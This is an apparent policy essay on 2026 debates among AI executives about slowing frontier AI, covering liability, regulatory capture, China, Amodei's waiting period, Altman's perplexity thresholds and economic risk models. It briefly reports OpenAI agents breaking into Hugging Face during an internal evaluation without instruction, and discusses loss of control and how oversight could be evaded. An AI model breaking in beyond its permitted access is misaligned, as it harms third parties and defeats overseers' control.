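Zuckerberg argues that each AI company should set its own pace, because he expects companies that release unsafe models to face lawsuits and lose customers. He made this argument in a post on 15 September 2026, three days after Amodei's essay (Mathur, 2026, *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls*). He repeated it later that month (The Express Tribune, 2026, *Zuckerberg pushes back against industrywide AI slowdown*).

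His reasoning works best for harm to customers. Someone whose AI agent deletes her files will look for another agent. But customers want an agent aligned with them, so a fraudster will be satisfied with one that helps him commit fraud. Liability should cover harm to other people, but a company can't pay more than its assets and insurance cover. If an attack did hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, many victims might get very little.

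Customers also can't punish a lab for systems they never see, and a lab that uses AI to develop better AI may run its most dangerous systems internally for months before selling anything. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, has acknowledged this danger, calling a race towards recursive self-improvement one of the riskiest routes to losing control of powerful models, according to Asianet Newsable's *META's Zuckerberg, Wang Push Back On Calls To Slow AI Progress*. Zuckerberg responds that labs should spend most of their computing power on serving people, as Meta has promised to do, and that more independent evaluators should examine their work. These measures would help, but they are voluntary, and a lab that declined them would keep any lead it gained. Meta's promise also suits its own business, because it has billions of users to serve.

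Zuckerberg assumes that lost business and lawsuits cost developers as much as the harm they cause. Researchers could check whether developers lose business after serious failures, and whether harmed people who aren't customers recover their losses. He expects feedback from customers and lawsuits to correct bad products. This is closer to Ries's view than to Thiel's, and owes little to the parts of founder ideology that favor resisting feedback. His argument fits the sincere belief in free markets that Broockman and Malhotra found among technology founders.

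Andreessen argued in 2023 that misuse of AI needs no new laws. He accepts that AI will help criminals and hostile governments, but says that hacking, theft and making bioweapons are already crimes. He would ban new bad uses as people find them, and he wants governments and companies to build AI defences. This is a serious answer to deliberate misuse, since a general restriction on AI would burden many people who have done nothing wrong. It is much weaker for accidents. A person who broke into Hugging Face would presumably be committing a crime, but nobody ordered the agents to break in. Prosecution also comes only after the harm, which may be irreversible.

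Jensen Huang has called for some AI regulation, although he has also said that market forces make new laws unnecessary. After meeting Trump in late 2025, he said that different rules in each state would bring the industry to a standstill and that federal regulation was the smartest way forward, wallstreet-online's *Nvidia-CEO Huang warnt vor neuen Chip-Exportgesetzen* reported. In June 2026 he told the Associated Press that AI needs some government regulation and safety standards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says society needs 'new social norms'* (2026). That December he supported access to open and closed models provided they have suitable evaluation and security safeguards, IBTimes UK's *'We Cannot Make the Same Mistake'* reported. He seems to object to fragmented or early rules, and he hasn't said clearly which binding rules he would accept.

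In the June interview, Huang compared AI to cars. He said society adapted to cars by adding sidewalks and crosswalks and keeping children from playing in the street. The comparison supports optimism, but part of the adaptation came from governments, which built the crosswalks and introduced driving licences, speed limits and, in the United States in the 1960s, federal safety standards for cars.

In *AI #188*, the blogger Zvi argues that a podcast interview with the journalist Ezra Klein explains Huang's confidence. Huang regards alignment as an engineering problem, so he expects the labs to solve it. Zvi thinks he would become a safety hawk if they couldn't, because he comes from a chip business whose products have to work every time. Huang's confidence in engineers assumes that the labs can solve alignment before capabilities outrun them, which the industry's success with chips doesn't establish.

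Some opponents of new rules fear regulatory capture, meaning rules that end up serving the companies they were meant to restrain. Andreessen uses a story from economics about America's ban on alcohol. Baptists supported the ban because they thought drink was evil, while bootleggers profited from selling illegal liquor, and he says the bootleggers usually win. He casts sincere believers in AI risk as the Baptists and chief executives who want protection from competitors as the bootleggers. His example from finance is the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which followed the banking crisis. He says the largest banks grew much larger after it passed, though that is poor evidence that the law caused their growth.

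*The Little Tech Agenda* (Andreessen and Horowitz, 2024) called bad government policy the biggest threat to startups. The concern is reasonable. If testing a model to a regulator's satisfaction cost $20 million, a company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it on the test, while a startup with $10 million couldn't afford the test at all.

David Sacks, an investor and former White House adviser on AI, has applied the same argument to Anthropic. In August 2026 he compared a proposed body for testing models before release to a "DMV for AI" (DMVs are American vehicle-licensing offices, notorious for long queues). Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), an article strongly sympathetic to Sacks, reported the comparison. He predicted delay and "pure regulatory capture". Amodei replied that month that Silicon Valley wrongly treats all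 regulation as capture, while many people outside it see regulation as a limit on corporate power. Sacks answered that rich industry groups often persuade governments to write the rules they want.

Both descriptions fit some laws. A rule that applies only to frontier companies, like the one Amodei proposed in November, would spare small startups for now. Andreessen would probably answer that the threshold won't stay where it is, since he considers the slippery slope inevitable after watching social media restrictions expand. Researchers can test whether a given rule helps large companies by comparing compliance costs, market shares and new entrants before and after it.

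Sacks also told labs that want to slow down to do so without asking anyone's permission, according to ynet's *אחרי סוף השבוע המטורף*. Slowing down is a good test of a lab's sincerity, but a lab that does so may lose ground to a less careful rival.

### Rivalry with China

Andreessen ended his 2023 essay with what he called the greatest risk of all, that China would achieve global dominance in AI and the West would not. His answer was to drive AI into the American economy as fast and as hard as possible. President Trump made a similar case against the calls for pacing in September 2026, declaring that the United States led China and that whoever wins in AI wins. Sacks predicted that China would win if American models had to wait for a regulator's approval. The argument needs three premises:

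- China will keep advancing if the United States slows down.
- The slowdown would be long enough for China to catch up or take the lead.
- Chinese leadership in AI would be worse than the extra risk of building fast.

This argument depends heavily on the size of the lead. If American companies are nine months ahead and slow down by three months, they will still be ahead even if China doesn't slow down. With a lead of one month, the same slowdown would put them behind. Andreessen's essay gives no estimate of the lead. Trump's claim that America is ahead, taken alone, makes a short slowdown look safer.

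In November 2025, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang told the Financial Times that China was going to win the AI race, citing its cheaper energy and looser regulation. Hours later he said that China was "nanoseconds behind", according to Quartz's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang backtracks after saying 'China is going to win'*. In citing looser regulation, he left out that China has required security assessments for many public chatbots since 2023. Neither statement measures the lead, which would require comparing the best models on the same tests over time, and separately comparing chips and the number of people using AI, because a country can lead in one and trail in another.

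Slowing American AI development might slow China's too, if Chinese developers learn partly by copying American models. The two governments could also agree on limits, but the Chinese side had given little encouragement by September. Global Times, a newspaper close to the Chinese government, dismissed Amodei's plan as a Cold War method for holding China back, ynet reported. Trump's camp thought the same plan would help China. These claims about its effect can't both be right, though each side had an obvious reason to say the plan would help the other.

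Huang uses the rivalry with China to argue for selling more chips abroad. In prepared remarks to Congress on 1 December 2026, he said export restrictions could give China's Huawei a protected home market from which to expand, as it did in 5G mobile networks. He thinks American influence depends on other countries building with American technology. But China can refuse to depend on that technology, as it did in 2025 when Beijing shut Nvidia out. Huang said Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen to zero.

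Chips sold to China also help it build competing AI. The Trump administration approved shipments of nearly 900,000 advanced chips from Nvidia and its rival AMD to Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, Head Topics reported. An official who thinks a slowdown of a few months would be disastrous because of China should also be very worried about those shipments. Huang can answer that selling chips delays Huawei's rise, but his company makes money from the sales. He called the Chinese market a $50 billion opportunity in 2025, according to Asianet Newsable's *Jensen Huang Warns China Just 'Nanoseconds' Behind US In AI Race*.

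The argument is just as hard to apply to open-weight models, whose core components anyone can download and modify. In a letter earlier in 2026, Huang urged the government to avoid "premature restrictions" on them, and Andreessen's firm co-signed it. Chinese companies dominate open-weight AI, so American open models would give startups an alternative. But Chinese developers can download the American models too, which makes it harder to keep a lead. Amodei disagreed with parts of the letter because a capable enough open model could help someone develop a biological weapon. The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang's return to Nvidia brings open-weight AI debate to forefront* noted that open models increase demand for Nvidia's chips, while Anthropic and OpenAI make money by selling access to closed ones.

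Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive that November over a scandal in his private life, and on 23 November the board announced that it would reinstate him. Trump and Vice President JD Vance had intervened, partly because they saw Huang as a protector of American open-weight models, according to people familiar with the matter cited by The Straits Times. In *AI #196*, Zvi attributed Trump's intervention to the fall in the stock market.

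The China argument draws mainly on the founder belief in dominating a huge market before anyone else does. Huang also told the Financial Times that "cynicism" was holding the West back and that it needed more optimism. But many people unfamiliar with startup thinking also fear losing a race to a rival power, so using the argument is weak evidence of founder ideology.

Huang's handling of chip smuggling shows more about how he responds to feedback. In May 2025 he said there was no evidence that anyone was diverting AI chips to China, although prosecutors in Singapore had already charged executives at one Nvidia customer. According to IBTimes Australia's *Nvidia Changes Its Tune on China Chip Smuggling*, in December 2026 he acknowledged to a House committee that smuggling was a "complex problem" and told the Senate that he hadn't seen Nvidia's place in geopolitics clearly enough until recently.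 He denied that Nvidia had done anything wrong. The delay could be due to a founder's habit of discounting early bad news, but it could also be due to the money Nvidia made from selling chips. He also changed his tone only when Congress was questioning him and could tighten the export rules.

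## Public arguments for building AI while slowing its pace

Amodei, Altman and Musk run companies that build a technology they have called a threat to humanity. Amodei has put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25%, according to Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*. Musk has long put the odds of AI going bad at roughly 10 to 20%, according to The New York Times' *How AI risks are deepening divisions across Silicon Valley and Washington*. To the objection that such risks are a reason to stop, these founders reply that nobody is in a position to halt AI development, because other people will build powerful AI whatever the founders do.

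Amodei makes the most detailed case for building AI while slowing its pace. He argues that the risk of disaster depends on how carefully developers train their models, how well they can see what a model is doing, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong, so he rejects the idea that building AI carries a fixed chance of disaster. He thinks a careful company can therefore make the world safer than it would be without that company. He also thinks that staying out would mean losing AI's benefits or leaving the technology to authoritarian states.

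Suppose the chance of catastrophe would be 20% without Anthropic, and the company's example lowers it by five percentage points. If competition from Anthropic speeds up everyone's AI development and adds back three points, founding the company was still worthwhile, but if it adds seven, founding it was a mistake. Amodei acknowledges both effects but estimates neither, saying only that Anthropic's record validates the strategy.

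### The race to the top

Amodei's "race to the top" is his theory that Anthropic can improve other companies by adopting a responsible practice, showing that a company can afford it, and relying on market pressure to spread it. He doesn't use the phrase to mean rushing to build safe AI before someone builds an unsafe version. His main example is recruiting. When a candidate chooses Anthropic because of a particular practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that once a few candidates have done so, other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

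Some practices have spread between AI companies by example. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties stricter safeguards to more capable models, in September 2023. Anthropic's *Paris AI Summit* describes it as the first policy of its kind and notes that more than 16 companies later committed to safety plans. But the British and South Korean governments had asked companies for those commitments at a summit in 2024, so Anthropic's example wasn't the only cause. The evidence that one company influenced another is better for embedded evaluators. Amodei promised on 12 September 2026 to admit them, and Altman made the same promise that day, calling it a great idea.

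Rivals may copy Anthropic's good practices because they compete with it for staff, but they can also point to its retreats from safety commitments to excuse their own. The third version of Anthropic's policy, for example, dropped the company's unilateral commitment to slow down or stop when it couldn't give enough assurance about risk. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, included this change in a list of complaints about the company, which thezvi discusses in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

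The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic pulls rivals towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety practice, and he thinks even the best practice so far is badly inadequate. He adds that a company could set an example from second place. Amodei concedes that this works to some extent, though less powerfully. Calvin's list also includes a less guarded remark from Anthropic, "you can't do safety from second place". If that were true, the company could never slow down enough to lose its lead, however dangerous its models became.

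### Effective altruism and Anthropic's founders

Effective altruism is a movement whose members use evidence and calculation to find out how to do the most good. Many of them concluded that preventing an AI catastrophe was among the best uses of money and talent, because so many lives were at stake and so few people worked on it. Several early investors in Anthropic had ties to the movement, including the cryptocurrency founder Sam Bankman-Fried, whom a jury later convicted of fraud. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and later joined the company. Amodei told Wired in 2025 that she doesn't identify with the term "effective altruism".

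Some convictions that look like founder ideology may instead come from effective altruism. In a 2016 essay on "hits-based giving", Karnofsky argued that philanthropists should accept many failures in return for a few enormous successes, and he compared this to venture capital. Someone could therefore learn to back long shots from effective altruism rather than from Thiel. But effective altruists, unlike venture funds, are supposed to count everyone's losses, including the deaths of outsiders in a catastrophe.

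This might explain why Amodei both builds AI and wants to slow it down. An effective altruist who thought careful builders would lower the total risk would have a reason to build, and for the same reason would want to slow down once speed became the larger danger. This doesn't prove that Amodei reasons this way. Anthropic's founders also came from OpenAI, where they had learned to train large models, and starting a rival was a good career move whatever their ethics.

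### From transparency to a speed limit

Amodei argued against the 2023 proposal for a pause by asking what anyone would do with the extra time. He compared research on that year's weak models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now thinks an extra year or two of alignment work before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

The public needs time too, not just researchers. Amodei's case for pacing includes time for public deliberation, and a pause in 2023 would have provided some. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he complained that politics moves like Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. His best defence, in the same essay, is that detailed rules written in 2023, before the dangers had taken shape, might have burdened companies while missing the real risks. That was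 a good reason to delay detailed rules, but a weaker reason to delay creating an agency that could write them later.

Amodei's demands grew in stages. In 2025 Anthropic backed state laws that required companies to disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents. In January 2026 he wrote that democracies must move fast enough to outpace autocracies but carefully enough to avoid catastrophe, according to Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI’s fast coming changes*. By June he wanted something like the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft, with the power to block the release of models that failed safety tests. He warned that stronger measures might be necessary, perhaps quite soon, if AI came to resemble nuclear material more than aircraft. Because he named that condition in advance, his later proposals look less like an improvised change of mind.

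In September he set out three steps. First, each frontier company would admit embedded evaluators from an organisation such as METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, to check whether it kept its promises, much as bank supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. Second, AI companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress. They would need government help, because competition law generally bars rivals from agreeing to hold back products. Third, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone could verify compliance, while the United States kept its controls on chip exports.

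Employees of AI companies pressed for a slowdown before their chief executives did. Amodei's September essay links to their open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin (2026) lists a July appeal by 1,134 staff at OpenAI and other companies among the forerunners of OpenAI's later proposals. Most employees aren't founders, so founder ideology can't explain their support. Many own shares that a slowdown might make less valuable, so a purely financial explanation is harder to support too. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, thezvi thinks the letter's opponents want AI to go fast but imagine a future that isn't all that fast. If so, part of the disagreement is about what will happen rather than about values.

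### The five principles and the waiting period

On 30 November 2026 Amodei proposed five principles for a law on frontier companies, which Diario TI summarised:

1. Companies assess the risks each time they begin to train a new frontier model or use it internally, and they report serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or organisations they license, test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. Regulators can block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk is unacceptable.
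3. Every frontier company admits embedded evaluators.
4. A much more capable model has to wait 60 to 90 days before it can help to improve later frontier models.
5. An agency sets capability thresholds and can block a model that crosses one without a matching improvement in safety.

Unlike the June version, the proposal covers training and internal use as well as release. It would therefore apply to the internal systems that Zuckerberg's reliance on customers leaves unchecked. Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and companies to remain liable for harm they carelessly cause, even when they comply. But an earlier draft bill that leaked from his company, Anthropic, would have overridden so much state law that thezvi didn't think it was clearly better than no law.

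The waiting period is aimed at recursive self-improvement. Suppose a company has been working with model A and finishes training model B, which is far more capable. The rule would work roughly like this:

1. The wait begins, at first for 60 to 90 days.
2. During the wait, the company can't use B to make its next model, C, more capable. B can't write C's training code or design experiments for it.
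3. People can continue developing C with help from A, and they can use B for safety work.
4. Researchers study B to find out how it behaves and whether they can control it.
5. A qualified agency can extend the wait substantially. Otherwise B can start helping with C when the time is up.

The wait delays C by less than its full length, because work continues with A. Suppose C needs eight months of research at the speed A allows, and B would double that speed. Without the rule, C takes four months. With a wait of two and a half months, researchers do two and a half months' worth of work at the old speed and the remaining five and a half at double speed:

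2.5 + 5.5 ÷ 2 = 5.25 months

The rule delays C by 1.25 months, half the wait. If B made research ten times faster, C would take 0.8 months without the rule and 3.05 months with it, a delay of 2.25 months, or nine-tenths of the wait. The rule's effect grows from weak to strong as AI goes from helping researchers a little to doing nearly everything. Amodei likens the rule to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

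The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, estimates that over several generations of models the wait would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). These figures are very uncertain. Lifland also assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement, and calls this generous. Amodei's version covers only models with significantly greater capabilities, so a company might avoid the wait by making a series of small upgrades.

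Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, written by an OpenAI employee in a personal capacity, agrees that people must stay in control of how AI companies develop new models, but warns that alarm about recursive self-improvement could lead to rules against the ordinary use of AI to improve AI. Amodei doesn't object to that ordinary use, but the wait he proposes would still delay some harmless work, such as writing code that filters data, because it applies to everything a new model might do to improve the next one. The advantage of covering everything is that regulators wouldn't have to judge each use separately.

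### Altman: release early, then set limits

Altman's early case for building AI was based on iterative deployment. In "Planning for AGI and beyond" (February 2023), he argued that a gradual transition gives people and institutions time to adapt, whereas a company that worked in secret might eventually release a system that overwhelmed them. He also argued that each release would expose faults that developers had not anticipated.

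The approach works if mistakes are visible, survivable and quick to correct, and if the lessons still apply to the next model. The public learns nothing from it about a system that stays inside the company. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal evaluation, so caution about releasing them to customers couldn't have prevented it. Each release can also push rivals to hurry. ChatGPT gave millions of people time to get used to AI, but it also set off a race among companies that had been moving more slowly.

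In May 2023 Altman told a Senate subcommittee that the United States should create an agency to license the most capable AI systems and withdraw licences from companies that broke safety standards. Days later, he, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested an international inspectorate modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) also raised the possibility of limiting how much the capability of the best AI could grow each year. Companies and open-source projects working below a high capability threshold would not need a licence.

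By July 2024 Altman was stressing a different danger. *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure 'democratic AI'* (Ma, 2024) summarises a Washington Post article in which he described a choice between democratic and authoritarian AI and urged the United States to make sure the democratic kind prevailed. In May 2025 he told senators that requiring government approval before companies released powerful AI would be "disastrous" for America's lead, nearly reversing his testimony of two years earlier.

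In September 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face, Altman agreed that frontier AI development needed pacing. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) reports his view that progress should remain rapid but slower than it could be. He also said that American competitive pressure should never justify recklessness. *Should frontier AI development slow down?* (The Indian Express) reports that Altman, unlike Amodei, didn't think the companies had to wait for a law or an exemption from competition rules.

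Financial interest can explain much of this history. OpenAI led the field in 2023 and could have met the terms of a licence more easily than a newcomer. By 2025 its lead had shrunk, Chinese models had improved, and the new administration disliked regulation. But Altman's worry about AI goes back to his 2015 warning and seems to have lasted, while his support for binding rules has depended more on circumstances. He most recently changed course in response to serious bad news about his company's models, although senators and the press were also paying attention by then.

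### A limit without a number

On 30 November, the day Amodei published his five principles, Altman and Brockman proposed two of their own. The first would limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, though the limits could loosen as safety techniques and human abilities improve. The second would require a developer to show that it has sufficient safeguards before it goes past each of a series of capability thresholds. One reason OpenAI gives is that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond people's control if it were far beyond their understanding.

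Altman wrote on X that this was not a natural position for him to be excited about, adding, "I love technology, and I love technological acceleration, but I love people more" (reproduced in NDTV Profit, 2026).

To measure capability, Altman and Brockman favour perplexity alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and, before each token (a word or piece of a word), assigns a probability to every token that could come next. If it gave the tokens that actually appeared the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, then:

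perplexity = (1 ÷ (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ))^(1/n)

Suppose a passage has three tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, and the cube root of 64 is 4, so the perplexity is 4. On average, the model's predictions were as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely options. Lower perplexity is better.

Perplexity has advantages as a regulatory measure because a developer can calculate it while a model is still in training, and it tends to improve smoothly as models get larger. But scores are comparable only if every company uses the same passages and adjusts for different ways of dividing text into tokens. The passages must also be new to the models, since a model that has memorised them will score too well. Later training by trial and error can also make a model much better at hacking without improving its predictions of ordinary text.

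Perplexity is also a poor measure of how AI compares with people. In *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022), Shlegeris and colleagues found that even fairly small language models predicted the next token better than people did. By that measure, AI passed humans years before it could do most human jobs. Regulators could still use perplexity to decide when to examine a model more closely, but they would need other tests to judge how much smarter than people it is.

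The first threshold in OpenAI's plan would depend on monitorability, meaning whether people can still follow what a model is doing. Constantin points out that the plan doesn't say where that threshold should be, who would check that companies obey, or what would happen if they didn't. Altman and Brockman had described an inspectorate in 2023, but this plan doesn't include one. Without a specific threshold or an enforcer, a company can endorse the plan without changing what it does.

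Altman calls the proposal a high-level idea whose details will matter a lot, and choosing a number too early could mean choosing the wrong one. OpenAI has also published its own perplexity scores, which gives rivals useful information and makes it easier to agree on a common standard. Amodei's fifth principle has no numbers either, but he specifies the kind of agency that would choose them and gives it the power to block a model.

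### Musk, Hassabis and Nadella on who should decide

In March 2023 Musk signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks, asking all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. His new company, xAI, was registered in Nevada on 9 March, about two weeks before the letter appeared. A pause would have given xAI time to catch up, but Musk had already been warning about AI for years, so the timing doesn't show that he was insincere. When he presented xAI that July, he said that he would pause the most advanced AI if he could, but that a pause didn't seem realistic, so he would build it himself.

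He endorsed Amodei's September essay with the words "Dario is right". That summer he had suggested to the Economist that competitors should get a week or two to review each new model, because they understand the technology better than officials do and have an incentive to keep each other honest. Competitors do have an incentive to find faults, but they also have one to exaggerate them if that delays a rival, or to go easy on each other if every company wants quick approval. Their reviews could be useful, but someone else would have to decide whether to approve a model.

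Earlier in 2026 Hassabis proposed a standards body for frontier AI modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers under a government agency's supervision. The body would develop tests for national security risks. Hassabis thinks the industry would probably have to fund it so that it could afford enough computing power and hire first-rate researchers. Industry money would solve the shortage of expertise that worries Musk, but it would also give the companies influence over the body that tests them. A compulsory levy would reduce that influence, because no company could withhold its money after a bad result.

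Nadella welcomed pacing but objected to letting "a handful of entities" control it. He wanted broad representation from countries, companies and academia, and room for both closed and open-source models. These demands suit Microsoft, but they would be reasonable from anyone. Companies at the frontier know the most about the dangers, but they would also gain the most from rules written around their own methods. A larger group would take longer to agree, a serious drawback if Amodei is right about recursive self-improvement. Governments could let a broad group set the rules and a small group of experts run the tests.

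### Founder ideology in the case for pacing

Amodei is a definite optimist in Thiel's sense, even when he argues for slowing down. He describes a future in which AI cures diseases, then sets out numbered steps for getting there safely, including a waiting period specified in days. This resembles Thiel's example of the moon engineers, who calculated the route before launch. Altman and Brockman also have a goal, for people to control superintelligence, but their plan for reaching it is much less detailed.

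The belief that one's own company should lead also persists. Altman and Musk helped found OpenAI partly because they didn't trust Google to develop AI alone. Anthropic's founders then left OpenAI to build AI more carefully, and Musk, who had also left, started xAI. Each new company added a competitor to the race that worried its founders. Founders who each believe their company is the most careful all have a reason to build, even though at most one of them can be right.

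Amodei and a founder who follows Thiel respond differently to small early signals. The founder keeps going through discouraging news on the way to a distant goal. Amodei wants companies to look for bad news before each step, let outsiders look too, and wait if they find any. He treated the attack on Hugging Face as a warning to every frontier company, although it caused little damage. He can hold this view about safety and still ignore critics who say his business will fail.

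### Slow enough to matter?

Lifland supports most of the five principles but thinks they would leave too much risk. He expects it would take many years of slowdown before anyone knew how to align superintelligence with high confidence. That is much longer than America's lead over China, so he thinks an international agreement is probably necessary. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try hard to negotiate. If China insisted on racing, he would resume as slowly as he could without losing.

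Amodei replies that a pause is neither feasible nor desirable. He doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, thinks the benefits are great, and believes companies can build AI safely. He promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. thezvi objects that Amodei doesn't explain why he believes this or how he would find out if he were wrong. The promise would be worth more if Amodei named in advance the test results that would make Anthropic stop.

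Amodei hopes to gain an extra year or two for alignment, but according to Freedom Bunker, he estimates that American frontier companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. If only America slowed down, the delay could use up the whole lead. He would tighten controls on chips and limit China's remote access to data centres, which might lengthen the lead, and he would seek international coordination. If those measures failed, he would have to accept either a shorter delay or the loss of the lead, and unlike Amodei, Lifland says which he would choose.

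The two also disagree about what governments should limit. Amodei prefers thresholds based on capability and safety over caps on computing power. Lifland wants to cap the computing power that companies use for AI research. Inspectors can count chips more easily than they can decide whether a model is safe enough. But a cap would also restrict harmless research and become less effective as researchers learned to get more from each chip.

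Testing may be weak even with a law. thezvi doubts that anyone can specify a risk report that a determined company couldn't game. He also says that companies have withheld some of what employees see from embedded evaluators to protect trade secrets. METR published an alarming finding that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate, but Hyperdimensional notes that Anthropic removed so much data from the public version that sceptics found the finding hard to check.

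Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders would go much further, with a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. A ban would remove the need to trust any company's judgement about when to stop. But legislators would still have to define the forbidden level of capability, a threshold that Altman and Amodei have left open, and a national ban wouldn't bind China.

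### Capture and the stock market

Andreessen and Sacks suspect the leading companies of regulatory capture. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video startup Argil, complains that Amodei spends pages on aligning AI but none on aligning the proposed regulator's officials, who could shut it off. Le Pogam also thinks that rules only rich laboratories can satisfy would let them "close the club behind them", in Freedom Bunker's words. Huang and Isaac report in *Some in Silicon Valley are questioning the calls for an AI slowdown* that Sacks compared making a slowdown conditional on one's preferred regulations to blackmail.

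The charge fits some of the five principles better than others. A startup approaching the frontier would have to pay for testing and evaluators just as it became a threat to Anthropic. The waiting period, by contrast, falls hardest on whoever has the most capable model, since a rival still using older models could carry on while the leader waited. An exemption from competition law deserves the most suspicion, because companies allowed to agree to slow research could also use their meetings to protect prices or market share. Governments could restrict those meetings to safety thresholds and require officials to attend.

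Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile opinion piece, alleges that the outside evaluators would belong to a network of effective altruists tied to Anthropic by money, marriage and friendship. Some of the ties are real, but the article gives no example of an evaluator who softened a finding because of them. Evaluators should have to disclose such ties and should be barred from assessing companies in which they or their families have a stake. Friends of Anthropic might also be too harsh on its rivals, so a government should license several evaluators with different backgrounds.

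Critics also connect Amodei's warnings with Anthropic's sale of shares. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei’s new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* noted that the company filed draft paperwork for its stock-market listing in early June 2026, about when he published his policy essay. Warnings about AI's power can advertise a product, but they can also frighten investors and attract regulators. American law also requires companies that sell shares to disclose serious risks, so the warnings are weak evidence of his motive.

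Anthropic has reportedly promised to spend at least $518 billion on computing infrastructure over about a decade, and about 80% of that is non-cancellable, according to Common Dreams' article on the public offerings. With these commitments, the company can't easily go without revenue from new models, and public shareholders will ask about that revenue every quarter. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) reported that OpenAI, by contrast, said in September it would hold off on going public that year while it continued its safety work. A long delay to Anthropic's new models would now be stronger evidence of conviction than one before its listing, because it would cost the company more.

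## Formal models of how much risk speed is worth

Amodei puts the chance that AI goes really badly at 25%, and he is still building it. Whether that makes sense depends on what he expects to gain, how much he values it, and whether waiting would lower the danger. Economists have built models that put numbers on these assumptions. According to an article from SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, Charles Jones had seen developers and investors such as Altman acknowledge both AI's promise and its danger. He did some rough calculations out of curiosity, and the results surprised him.

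### When to switch the AI off

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines an AI that raises everyone's consumption by g a year but has a probability d each year of killing everyone. Society chooses how many years, T, to run it. The chance of surviving is e^(−dT), and survivors keep the higher consumption, c₀e^(gT), for good. Society therefore wants to maximise:

e^(−dT) × u(c₀e^(gT))

Here u(c) is the wellbeing a person gets from a year of life at consumption c, and death counts as zero. Running the AI a little longer adds g × c × u′(c) to yearly wellbeing, where u′(c) is the value of one more unit of consumption. It also puts the whole of u(c) at risk with probability d. Society should stop when the two are equal:

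d × u(c) = g × c × u′(c)

u(c) ÷ (c × u′(c)) = g ÷ d

The left side of the second line is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones values a year of an American's life at about $250,000 and puts average consumption at about $40,000 a year, so the value today is about 6. It rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose by dying and gain less from another dollar. If g is 10% and d is 1%, society should run the AI until the value reaches 10.

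How fast it rises depends on curvature, which measures how quickly extra money loses its value. With a curvature of 1, called logarithmic utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. With a curvature of 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before. If today's consumption is 1, the two cases work out like this:

- **Curvature 1:** a year of life is worth 6 + ln(c). It reaches 10 when ln(c) = 4, so consumption has to grow 55-fold, which takes 40 years. The chance of extinction is 1 − e^(−0.4), or 33%.
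- **Curvature 2:** a year of life is worth 7c − 1. It reaches 10 when c = 11/7, a rise of 57%, which takes 4.5 years. The chance of extinction is 4%.

Both results match Jones's own table, which also gives 2.4 years and 2% for a curvature of 3.

Jones says he made up his values for d, and the answer is very sensitive to them. If d is 2%, then g/d is 5, which is below 6, so society should never start the AI in any of the three cases. The cutoff is about 1.7% a year. Two people with logarithmic utility who disagree only about whether the danger is 1% or 2% a year would therefore disagree about whether to run the AI for 40 years or never turn it on.

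### What a huge gain is worth

With a curvature of 2, wellbeing is 7 − 1/c, which gives people today 6 and would give them 7 with infinite wealth. In this version of the model, nobody should accept more than a one-in-seven chance of death for unlimited wealth. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) similarly concludes that with any curvature above 1, a planner acting for everyone would avoid transformative AI in nearly all scenarios unless it was almost completely safe.

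A venture fund that counts every dollar equally has a curvature of zero. With the same starting values and a 1% yearly risk, it would never switch the AI off. After 100 years the chance of survival would be 37%, but consumption would be about 22,000 times higher, so the expected payoff would still be rising. Investors reason this way about power-law returns, but they can spread their money across 20 companies, and nobody can spread this bet.

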